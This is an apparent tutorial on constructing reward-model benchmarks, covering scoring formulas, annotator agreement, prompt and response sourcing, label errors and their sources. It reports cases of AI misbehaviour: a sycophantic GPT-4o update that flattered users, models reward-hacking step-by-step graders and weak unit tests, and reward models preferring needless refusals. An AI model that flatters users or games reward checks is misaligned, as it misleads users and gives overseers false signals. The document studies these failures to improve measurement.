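# Building reward-model benchmarks with human-verified quality labels

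## What a reward model is and what a benchmark for one contains

A reward model scores or ranks responses to a prompt, and developers use its output to train other models or to select among their responses. It usually takes a prompt and one response and produces a single number, which stands in for a human reader's opinion. Nobody can read every answer that a language model writes during training, so developers collect a limited number of comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers, fit a reward model to them, and let it score the rest. A benchmark for reward models is a fixed collection of prompts and responses, labeled to show which responses are better. Researchers run a reward model on the collection and count how often its scores agree with the labels.

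Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning. A language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The cycle then repeats. When people supply the comparisons used to train the reward model, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward models as "proxy objectives". The algorithm promotes whatever earns a high score, including habits that the people who supplied the comparisons never wanted.

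Best-of-N selection, the other main use, does not change the language model's parameters. The language model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than a hundred reward models this way, with N set to 16. Developers can also combine the two uses by training on the top-scored responses, which *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, lists as rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

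### From preferences to numbers

To build a standard reward model, developers take a language model and add a small final layer that produces one number for the whole response instead of a prediction of the next word. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a labeller preferred. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the preferences. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a reader prefers A is

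$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72, so the chance that the reader picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result because, as Lambert points out, the formula depends only on the difference between the scores. A single score therefore means little by itself. This kind of training doesn't set a fixed zero point, and a response that scores 2 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 1 on another.

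Training makes the labelled preferences more probable under the model. For each pair, the developer computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice, and adjusts the model to reduce it. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. If the labeller chose B, the adjustment is also larger, and it raises B's score and lowers A's. This adjustment is the same whether the labeller preferred B or clicked it by mistake.

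A judge model, by contrast, is a general language model that receives written instructions, the prompt and the responses, and writes a verdict. One influential set of instructions, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, tells the model to act as "an impartial judge", disregard the order and length of the two responses, explain its comparison briefly and finish with a letter for the better response or for a tie. When researchers test a judge model as a reward model, they also call it a generative reward model. It needs no special training on preference pairs, and a person can check its explanation, although the explanation may not match the computation that produced the verdict.

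Whether dedicated reward models or judge models do better depends on the task. Lambert reports that judge models tend to score lower on benchmarks. Malik and colleagues also found that a small dedicated model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest overall score, with 84.1 points against 79.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge. On mathematics, however, Gemini scored 89.8 and the Skywork model 77.6. These models date from 2025, and newer general models may have changed the ranking, but the different result on mathematics is a good reason to distrust a single overall score.

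### One item, taken apart

In one mathematics item from RewardBench 2, the prompt is to classify triangle ABC, whose angles measure 27°, 73° and 80°. One of the four candidate responses works through the angles and concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. The other three call it obtuse, two of them on the grounds that 80° is greater than 90°. The reference label marks the first response as chosen and the other three as rejected.

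The reward model under test receives the prompt and the responses and never the label. Often it also lacks the material that the labeller worked from, such as an answer key. Suppose that it gives the four responses these (invented) scores:

| Response | Reference label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Acute scalene | Chosen | 1.2 |
| Obtuse, first version | Rejected | 0.4 |
| Obtuse, second version | Rejected | 1.5 |
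| Obtuse, third version | Rejected | −0.3 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response above a rejected one. If a prompt has three rejected responses and the model scores the chosen response above two of them, it wins two pairs out of three. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the original RewardBench, used this measure with one rejected response per prompt. Accuracy on such a benchmark is the percentage of prompts won, and random scoring gets 50%.

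Best-of-4 accuracy counts an item as correct only if the chosen response outscores all three rejected ones, so in the example the reward model fails the whole item because of the 1.5. Random scores would pass 25% of items. Malik and colleagues adopted this format for most of RewardBench 2 because the lower chance baseline leaves more room to tell models apart, especially on hard material, where many score close to chance. A reward model that wins 90% of its pairs would pass only about 73% of four-way items (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if its errors were independent. In practice they cluster, because a chosen response that is scored too low tends to lose to several rejected responses at once, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.

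Neither measure reflects the size of the gap, so a win by a hundredth of a point counts as much as a win by five. This is one reason some benchmarks add other metrics.

### Who says which response is better

Labels can come from programs, stronger models and people, and RewardBench 2 uses all three. For a prompt that requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, a short program can check each response. For factual accuracy, two language models judged each response independently, and Malik and colleagues kept a label only where both agreed. For mathematics, a majority vote over sampled answers produced the initial labels, and the researchers then checked every item by hand because software that extracts a final answer from running text breaks easily. Benchmark builders can also avoid judging finished responses by deliberately making one of them worse. The original RewardBench pairs correct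 code with versions that contain bugs, so the better response is known from the start.

People are the usual last resort when the other two sources are in doubt, which raises the matter of how far to trust the people. A common test is to have two annotators label the same items separately and compare. Raw agreement is the share of items on which they gave the same answer. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate, since two annotators who both say "yes" to nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

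$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator had assigned the same number of yeses and noes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether an assistant can tell when a user's remembered preference suits the situation, using pairs of situations that should differ only in whether the preference suits them. Two annotators judged whether each of 200 pairs made a properly controlled comparison. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so their raw agreement was 99.5%. But when one annotator accepts everything and the other accepts 99.5% of items, the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is also 0.995, so the numerator of kappa is zero and kappa is zero too.

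Kappa is zero here because the annotators disagreed on the only pair in which either saw a fault, so the data give no evidence that they would recognise the same faults. This does not show that either was careless, but someone who ticked "accept" 200 times without reading would have produced the same figures as the first annotator. Lu and colleagues also conclude that agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions. On another of their questions, both annotators accepted all 400 items, which leaves kappa undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

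In their other results, kappa behaves as one would hope. The annotators agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference applied in each of 400 situations, with a kappa of 0.985. That raw agreement is almost the same as the earlier 99.5%, but the benchmark was designed so that the preference applied in about half of the situations, and chance would therefore have produced only about 50% agreement. When they judged which candidate replies were acceptable, raw agreement fell to 87.72% and kappa was 0.728. This lower raw agreement is much better evidence of a shared standard than the 99.5% was. Some researchers call kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but those ranges are based on the opinion of the people who proposed them, and kappa changes with how common each answer is. When annotators check proposed labels, most of which are presumably right,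 the counts of acceptances and rejections should be reported alongside raw agreement and kappa.

### From RewardBench to the benchmarks of 2026

Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out portions of the preference data used for training. Disagreement among annotators limited accuracy on these portions to between 60 and 70%, and several newer datasets had no test portion. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench to fill this gap, using pairs in which one response is worse for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement, and ran more than 80 models on it. Other general benchmarks soon followed, including RM-Bench, which varies style and subtle content, and PPE, which combines 16,038 human preference pairs with 2,555 prompts that have 32 responses each. RewardBench 2 was released in 2025 with mostly unpublished prompts from real users, and models scored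 about 20 points lower on it than on the original. It was still in use in September 2026, when *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) listed it alongside PPE, RMB and JudgeBench. The new benchmarks of 2026 are narrower. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) covers instruction following, *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether a reward model can adapt to prompts that call for different styles, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal questions. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) covers the preferences of individual users, and the best frontier model tested on it, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain.

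### Why a wrong label matters

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, depends on reward models because models trained with them inherit their mistakes. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert traces the fault to a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, whose signal overpowered the primary rewards during reinforcement learning. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics.

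Such an error can spread beyond the setting where it began. A reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about creatures, and mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the same habit in that model.

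Label errors in a benchmark can mislead developers who use it to choose a reward model or to judge whether a new one is an improvement. If a label marks the wrong response as better, a reward model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct, and one that avoids it is scored as wrong. RewardBench 2 has 160 items on precise instruction following and averages six domains with equal weight, so ten wrong labels in that domain can move a model's overall score by about one point, when only half a point separated third place from fourth in the published ranking.

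*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) gives an example of such a label. The prompt asks about business etiquette in Japan. The response marked as better states that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings, while the one marked as worse covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality. In a large body of training data, an error like this may have little effect among many sound comparisons, but a benchmark uses each label as the truth. Land and Bikel found that makers of later benchmarks copy such labels along with the items.

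## Choosing prompts and generating the candidate responses

Benchmark builders start by collecting prompts and obtaining good and bad responses to each one. These choices limit what the quality labels can later measure. If the good responses are also the longer ones, or all come from one author, a reward model can pick them out without judging their quality. Several well-known benchmarks have contained a surface clue like this.

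### Where the prompts come from

Public tests for language models are the easiest source of prompts, because their problems usually come with an answer key or a checking program. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes the prompts for one part of its PPE benchmark from five such tests, using up to 500 from each. The tests cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also takes its chat, coding and mathematics prompts from public tests.

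Reusing prompts from existing tests causes two problems. Language models may have been trained on the test problems and their solutions, which researchers call contamination, and a reward model built from one may score a correct answer highly because the language model memorised it. Reuse also weakens the evidence that a benchmark is useful. Researchers often check a benchmark by testing whether reward models that score well on it also help language models do well on tests such as MATH, a collection of competition problems. If the benchmark's prompts come from MATH, a match between the two results may only reflect the shared problems.

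For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues therefore wanted prompts that were not in any public test. They started with unreleased questions from WildChat, a project that records chatbot conversations with the users' consent. Automatic classifiers rated the questions for quality and sorted them by topic, and the researchers inspected the results. They also checked for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations, a step called decontamination. Further checking by hand cut the set from about 3,000 promising prompts to 1,865.

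About 70% of the prompts are unseen questions from users. The 450 safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an earlier collection about when a model should decline a request. The researchers used AI models to help write the 102 prompts in the Ties domain, each of which has several equally good answers. In the instruction-following domain, they added a constraint to each user's question, such as answering without the letter u. They dropped combinations that made no sense, such as a rule about variable names attached to a question unrelated to code.

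User prompts also have drawbacks. They come without reference answers, and correct answers to them differ in units, rounding and length, which makes automatic checking harder. Models can also train on the prompts once researchers publish them. For the other part of PPE, Frick and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. They sampled 50,000 of these comparisons, filtered out duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and took the benchmark's preference pairs from the rest. Because visitors keep submitting new questions, the researchers can collect another set when models have trained on the old one.

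Some builders combine prompts from several sources and filter them heavily. *IF-RewardBench* began with about 24,600 instructions from real applications, 14 public benchmarks, and language models told to write complicated ones. Language models scored the instructions for quality and complexity, a clustering program picked a representative subset, and people removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 3,978. Balancing the types of constraint cut the number to 2,459, and only 842 remained after the later labelling. These instructions make a demanding test, but they are harder than most of what users type, so scores on it are weak evidence of how a reward model performs on easy requests.

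*LegalRewardBench* draws its prompts from in-house legal tasks, existing legal benchmarks and past exams, and requires a reference answer for every prompt. Many prompts originally asked only for a final answer. *LegalRewardBench* rewrote all except the writing tasks to ask for an analysis first, because a correct final answer can hide faulty reasoning.

### Sampling responses from many models

One way to get both good and bad responses is to give the same prompt to many language models of differing ability. *LegalRewardBench* used roughly 30 models from more than ten families, with between 3 billion and a trillion parameters. A pool like this produces many kinds of naturally occurring mistakes.

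The drawback is that a response's quality can then be predicted from which model wrote it. In *LegalRewardBench*, strong closed models supplied a larger share of the chosen responses, and medium-sized models appeared more often among the rejected ones. A reward model could therefore score above chance by recognising a strong model's prose, even if it couldn't assess the legal content. Liu and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier benchmarks whose builders had saved money by pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's.

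A reward model's rankings depend partly on which language model wrote each response. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and compared how different reward models ranked them. Reward models built from a Llama model ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same held for the Qwen and Tulu families. The effect was slight but statistically significant. If most of the good responses in a benchmark came from Llama, reward models from that family would have an advantage. Malik and colleagues therefore drew on 20 models in all.

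In *LegalRewardBench*, the chosen responses are on average a third longer than the rejected ones (642.6 against 482.0). The gap is only 3% for questions of legal knowledge but 88% for decision tasks, such as predicting a criminal sentence. A simple check is to score a rule that always picks the longer response. If the rule does much better than chance, length is a clue to which response was chosen, and every reward model's score should be compared with the rule's.

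The published results weakly suggest such a clue in the decision tasks. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest general model tested, scored 63.5% on them and between 50 and 57% on everything else. But it scored only 50.1% on the analysis tasks, where the chosen responses are also much longer, so it was not simply picking the longer response every time. A legal answer may also be longer for a good reason, such as covering an argument that the shorter one missed.

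### Sampling one model repeatedly

Builders can remove the authorship clue by taking every response to a prompt from the same model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes solve a problem and sometimes fail. Frick and colleagues collected 32 responses per prompt from one of four models and checked each response with the original test's program. They call the mistakes "unforced" errors. Using one model per prompt also resembles how developers use reward models, which usually compare several attempts by one model in training and in best-of-N selection.

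The method works only for prompts that the model sometimes gets right. Frick and colleagues usually dropped a prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, so with 32 responses they kept prompts with 4 to 28 correct ones. They had a good reason for the lower limit, because a rare correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess that follows nonsensical reasoning. But the limit also removes problems that the model does solve, though rarely, and a good reward model would be most valuable on those. Liu and colleagues used repeated sampling for coding and mathematics, and generated all the responses with GPT-4o. They started with 984 coding prompts and ended with 228 items, because they needed at least one correct and one incorrect response to each prompt.

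Instruction following gives another reason to take all the responses to a prompt from one model. If one response obeys a constraint but is dull, and another breaks it but is excellent, it is unclear which a reward model should score higher. Malik and colleagues found that taking all four responses from the same model kept their general quality about equal, so the constraint determined which was better. They also removed the harshest constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because obeying them spoiled the writing. *IF-RewardBench* also uses one model for each instruction, with eight responses per instruction, but draws on 16 models across the benchmark. Its annotators later removed pairs in which the responses differed markedly in style.

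Even after all this, length can still hint at which response is correct. Frick and colleagues included an entry called NaiveVerbosityModel in their results, whose name suggests that it rewards only length. It scored about chance on mathematics (50%) and general knowledge (48%), but only 31% on coding. If ties are rare, picking the shorter program would score about 69% on coding, and only one of the fifteen other entries did better. The reward models were presumably not following this rule, or they would have scored higher, but developers could improve a model's coding rank by training it to prefer shorter programs, without teaching it to find bugs.

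### Making a response worse on purpose

Sampling sometimes produces too few bad responses. When Malik and colleagues built their safety domain, nearly all recent models correctly declined the harmful requests. To get bad responses, they had to add older models and one model with little safety training. They also had to use system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question) that pushed other models to comply. An error that a builder produces deliberately is called an induced error.

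The simplest way to get a wrong response is to ask a model for one. RewardBench 2 did this for part of its factuality domain, using a system prompt to request subtle factual mistakes. The wrong responses then resemble normal ones in topic and general style, and the builder can generate as many as needed. The mistakes may be odd, though. In one published example, the prompt asks how Test cricket differs from the one-day game, and a rejected response mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, which even a reader who knew nothing about cricket might doubt.

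Malik and colleagues tested whether induced errors are easier to catch. They built versions of the factuality domain with rejected responses from ordinary sampling, from the error-inducing system prompt and from both, and reward models found the ordinary errors hardest. This supports Frick and colleagues' complaint that forcing errors biases what an error looks like. Using only ordinary errors would have left too few items, however, so the final domain combines 213 ordinary completions with 269 induced ones. Reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85, so the type of error had little effect on which models did well.

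A second technique alters the prompt. For the Focus domain of RewardBench 2, a language model rewrote each user's question slightly, and the rejected responses answer the rewritten question. One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected responses discuss its effects on international relations, its effects on the environment and the shift in American public opinion. All are well written, so a reward model cannot reject them for poor writing and has to compare each response with the question. However, a response to a rewritten question may still be a reasonable answer to the original. Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand but did not check every item.

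Dedicated reward models do very well on Focus. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.4, against 80.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge. Scores also depend heavily on training data. When Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on two different preference collections, it scored 71.3 with one and 93.7 with the other. The second collection may teach relevance better, or it may contain responses that went wrong in a similar way to those in Focus, in which case the reward model has learned to recognise the technique that produced them. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

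The third technique starts from a good response and inserts a mistake. For the chat part of RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer factual questions, then used a long series of examples to make it add factual errors to its own answers. People checked that the original answer was correct and that the error had been inserted. This technique produces the most closely matched pairs. In one pair, the correct response states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong response differs only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct response 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

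Inserting an error still tended to make the text longer. The detailed wrong answers in the chat part average 406 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 351 for the correct ones. In the safety part of RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the refusals to harmful requests and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful responses, so authorship is again a clue to which response is correct.

### The answer box in RewardBench's mathematics problems

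The best-documented surface clue was in the original RewardBench of 2024. In its mathematics part, people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed in *reWordBench* that every correct solution put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box, and every wrong one put it under the heading "# Answer". A program could therefore have scored 100% on this part by searching for the word "boxed".

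To test whether reward models used this, Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged. One reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The swap reversed the clue, so a model that relied on it completely would have dropped to near zero. The reward models evidently relied partly on the mathematics and partly on the box. In all, Wu and colleagues tried 28 kinds of alteration on RewardBench, most of them unrelated to mathematics, and 18 of them moved the best of seven dedicated reward models out of first place.

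The original mathematics scores already looked strange. In *RewardBench* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter reward model ArmoRM scored 98.7 on mathematics, while GPT-4o scored 72.5. Even the very small Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat scored 86.4. On Python code the models ranked as expected, with GPT-4o at 98.2, ArmoRM at 96.3 and Qwen at 68.3. The answer box may have helped the small models on mathematics. If GPT-4o favours text like its own, it may also have been at a disadvantage, because a closely related model wrote all the wrong solutions.

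Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, identified a broader difference between the two sets of solutions. People skip steps that seem obvious to them, while machines usually write them out, so a human solution is recognisable by its brevity whatever its format. Kim and colleagues built a replacement, RewardMATH, with one correct solution and nine incorrect ones per problem. According to *AceMath* (2024), the correct solution is GPT-4's rewrite of the human one, which removes most of the difference in style. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports that the incorrect ones come from 14 open and closed models.

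*AceMath* reports that most of the reward models that had scored above 95% on the old problems now scored around 30% or lower. Part of that drop comes from the format, which is stricter than best-of-4 because the correct solution has to beat nine others. Random scores would put the correct solution first 10% of the time. A reward model that won 87.5% of its pairs would pass only 30% of these items if its errors were independent. So a drop from 95% to 30% doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model had been relying mostly on style.

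The change in ranking is better evidence, because a harder format alone would tend to lower every model's score without changing their order much. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* describes a small reward model, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, that was among the best on RewardBench's mathematics. On RewardMATH, it scored below the model that had come last on RewardBench. RewardMATH may have its own clue to which solutions are correct, because GPT-4 wrote all the correct ones and a mixture of models wrote the incorrect ones. The low scores suggest that few reward models were using this clue in 2024, but a developer could train one to do so.

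Reward models with this weakness are still in use. *Reward Under Attack* (ICML 2026) tested reward models that grade mathematical solutions step by step and found that they often gave high scores to text that only sounded like careful reasoning. A language model trained to maximize these scores received nearly perfect ones but got the mathematics right less than 4% of the time. A benchmark that contains the same clue would rate such reward models highly.

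### Crossing correctness with style

Builders can also keep differences in style in the benchmark and control them. Liu and colleagues included every response in RM-Bench in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type. The Markdown version was GPT-4o's normal output. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make the plain-text version and summarised that to make the concise one. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three wrong responses, and pairing each correct one with each wrong one gives nine comparisons.

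The results for one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, on the chat questions show how much this reveals. The figures are the percentages of pairs in which it scored the correct response higher:

| Correct response | Against a concise wrong response | Against a detailed wrong response | Against a wrong response with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Detailed | 99.5 | 66.1 | 49.7 |
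| Detailed with Markdown | 100.0 | 80.3 | 66.7 |

Between two concise responses, the reward model usually finds the error. When the wrong response is detailed and the correct one concise, it picks the correct one in only 7 of 183 cases. (One table in the RM-Bench paper lists 129 chat items, but these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 183.)

Liu and colleagues average the nine figures in three groups. Easy accuracy covers the three pairings in which the correct response has the richer style, Normal the three in which the styles match, and Hard the three in which the wrong response has the richer style. This reward model scores 93.3% on Easy, 72.1% on Normal and 18.6% on Hard. A rule that always picked the longer response would score close to 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and close to 0% on Hard, or about 50% overall. The reward model does better than the rule overall, but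 its accuracy also falls from Easy to Hard. Among the stronger reward models of 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average over all topics, 70.1%, and its Hard accuracy was 46.6%.

The design has weak points. A summary can leave out the sentence that contained the error, so the concise versions need a fresh check. The styles also differ less in length for some topics than for others. Correct coding responses average 503 tokens in the concise style and 628 in the detailed one, while correct chat responses average 40 and 351. The Normal comparisons are not perfectly matched in length, because inserting errors made the wrong chat answers longer.

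Style bias of this size still occurs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a standard open preference collection and measured 87.6% accuracy on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. They trace the bias to the training data, citing earlier findings that people chose the longer response in 56 to 63% of pairs across open collections, and that reward models turned this mild tendency into a strong one. They then reweighted the training pairs to reduce the reliance on style and trained again. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, but the overall score barely changed, so a benchmark that reported only an average would have hidden both changes.

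The correction also lowered accuracy by 44.1 points on the Easy version of RM-Bench's prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For these prompts, the correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of the loss to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The longer response in those pairs was better because it answered the question, but a reward model that has learned to penalize length will sometimes score the refusal higher.

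## Reference scores from programs and stronger models

After collecting several responses to a prompt, a benchmark builder needs to score the quality of each one. Having people score them all from scratch is slow, and in fields such as law it is also expensive. Most builders instead have a program or a strong language model propose scores, which people then check. The proposed scores still matter because they determine which pairs of responses people see.

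### Unit tests

For coding prompts, a builder can label a program as correct if it passes every unit test for its task. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected result. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, so a program can pass them all and still fail on an input they don't cover.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how often this happens using MBPP+, an extension with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Of a small coding model's programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. Zhang then trained the model with the original tests as its reward and examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. Only 47.57% were verifiably wrong. Most of the others failed because an extra test rejected correct code, used an input that the task didn't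 allow, or expected a different convention, and some hit a time limit. The first version of the audit had classified 68.84% as wrong, but closer inspection found more of these cases. Adding tests catches more bugs but also rejects some correct programs.

These errors don't average out, because a set of tests that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. They are also concentrated in certain tasks. On the 77 training tasks that Zhang flagged beforehand, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Flagging required only sampling 16 programs per task and running both sets of tests on them, so a benchmark builder could run the same check and drop or repair the weak tasks.

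Suppose the chosen program in a pair passes MBPP's tests and the rejected one fails one of them. If each test is correct, the rejected program must be wrong, so a missing test can't reverse the label. But a missing test can let a wrong program be labeled correct, and a reward model's choice between two wrong programs is poor evidence of its ability to find bugs. A faulty test does more harm, because it can cause a correct program to be labeled as rejected.

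Weak tests seem to harm training less than they harm measurement. After 400 steps, Zhang's model, trained without the extra tests, scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new problems than a model trained with them, but its reward during training was 8.37 points higher. Weak tests can inflate benchmark scores in the same way.

### Matching answers and voting on them

A program can score a mathematics response by comparing its final answer with an answer key. The user-written problems in RewardBench 2 had no key, so Malik and colleagues sampled five responses from each of several strong models and treated the most common answer as correct. They then used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to identify which responses matched that answer, and it sometimes got even this comparison wrong.

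Majority voting works when the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority of five samples is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 15%. More votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win, and when it does, every response with the right answer is labeled as rejected. This is most likely on problems with a tempting mistake, which are also the problems where a good reward model would be most useful.

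*LegalRewardBench* scores two kinds of task by rule. For reciting a statute, it gives partial credit using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of characters that two texts share in the same order, allowing for gaps. One item asks for Article 22 of China's Family Education Promotion Law, which instructs parents, among other things, to avoid increasing a child's study burden. The Chinese text has about 65 characters. A response that left out the two characters for "avoid" would reverse that instruction but still score about 98 out of 100.

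The rule for predicted criminal sentences subtracts one point from 100 for each month of error. A prediction off by six months scores 94 whether the real sentence was eight months or twelve years, and all predictions off by 100 months or more score zero. Together the two rules cover 182 of the benchmark's 1,331 pairs. A judge model scored the responses in the rest.

### Labels from a model's overall rank

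Open-ended chat has no reference answer to match. For much of the chat section of the original RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues labeled responses by the overall performance of the models that wrote them. They measured performance by win rate on AlpacaEval, which is how often a judge model prefers a model's responses to those of a fixed comparison model. When a model with a high win rate and one with a low win rate answered the same prompt, they labeled the first model's response as chosen.

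The stronger of two models sometimes gives the worse answer. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how often, since the models' win rates against a common opponent imply a win rate between them. The last column below shows this estimate, which assumes the AlpacaEval judge's verdicts are correct.

| Subset | Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Estimated share of wrong labels |
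|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | GPT-4 Turbo (97.70% wins) | Alpaca 7B (26.46%) | 0.8% |
| Length | Llama 2 Chat 70B (92.66%) | Guanaco 13B (52.61%) | 8% |
| Hard | Tülu 2 DPO 70B (95.03%) | Davinci-003 (50.00%) | 5% |

Model rank is a safe guide to which response is better when the models are as far apart as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca. For the Length subset, Lambert and colleagues wanted two models whose responses were about equally long, so they had to accept a smaller difference in ability. Without human checking, one label in twelve might have been wrong in this subset. They read the pairs, so the published labels should be more accurate than that.

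### Judges that have to agree

A judge model can assess the response itself instead of its author's reputation, but it also makes mistakes. One remedy is to require a second judge to agree, as Malik and colleagues did for the factuality domain of RewardBench 2. They built its four-way items from GPT-4o's verdicts, then asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 which of the four responses was the most accurate. The two models disagreed on around 30% of the items, and the researchers discarded those.

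How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model finds the right response in 83% of items, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other three responses. They would then disagree on about 30% of items, as observed, and only 1.4% of the remaining labels would be wrong. Now suppose a shared error leads both models to the same wrong response in 10% of items. In the other 90%, each is right 81% of the time, and their mistakes are again independent and evenly spread. They would still disagree on about 30% of items, but 16% of the remaining labels would be wrong. We therefore can't infer the share of wrong labels from the discard rate alone. The filter probably also removes many of the hardest items, because capable models tend to disagree on those.

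Larger panels have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to catch cheaper graders' mistakes. Each panel model decided whether a response met each criterion in a rubric, a written list of what a good answer to the prompt should contain. When a cheaper grader said a response met a criterion, the researchers counted that as a mistake only if all three panel models disagreed.

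To test the panel's reliability, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail judgements in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which is the average of an F1 score for failures and one for passes. The score for failures combines the share of a grader's "fail" verdicts that the experts shared with the share of the experts' "fail" verdicts that the grader matched. The score for passes does the same for "pass" verdicts. Averaging the two means a grader can't score well by passing everything. The three panel members and the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, no better than a single member.

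If each panel member had caught 80% of the failures and their mistakes had been independent, all three would have caught the same failure only 51% of the time, so a unanimous verdict would have missed far more failures than any one member. A majority vote of three independent graders who are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. The real panel's verdicts were instead much like a single grader's. On another set of responses, each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria.

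Some of the remaining disagreement with the experts may come from the experts' own inconsistency, which no panel could remove. Human graders agree with one another to a similar degree on comparable datasets. Still, a benchmark builder should not assume that a label three frontier models agree on is much safer than one model's label. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel as a stronger reference but not as the truth.

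### Scoring against a rubric

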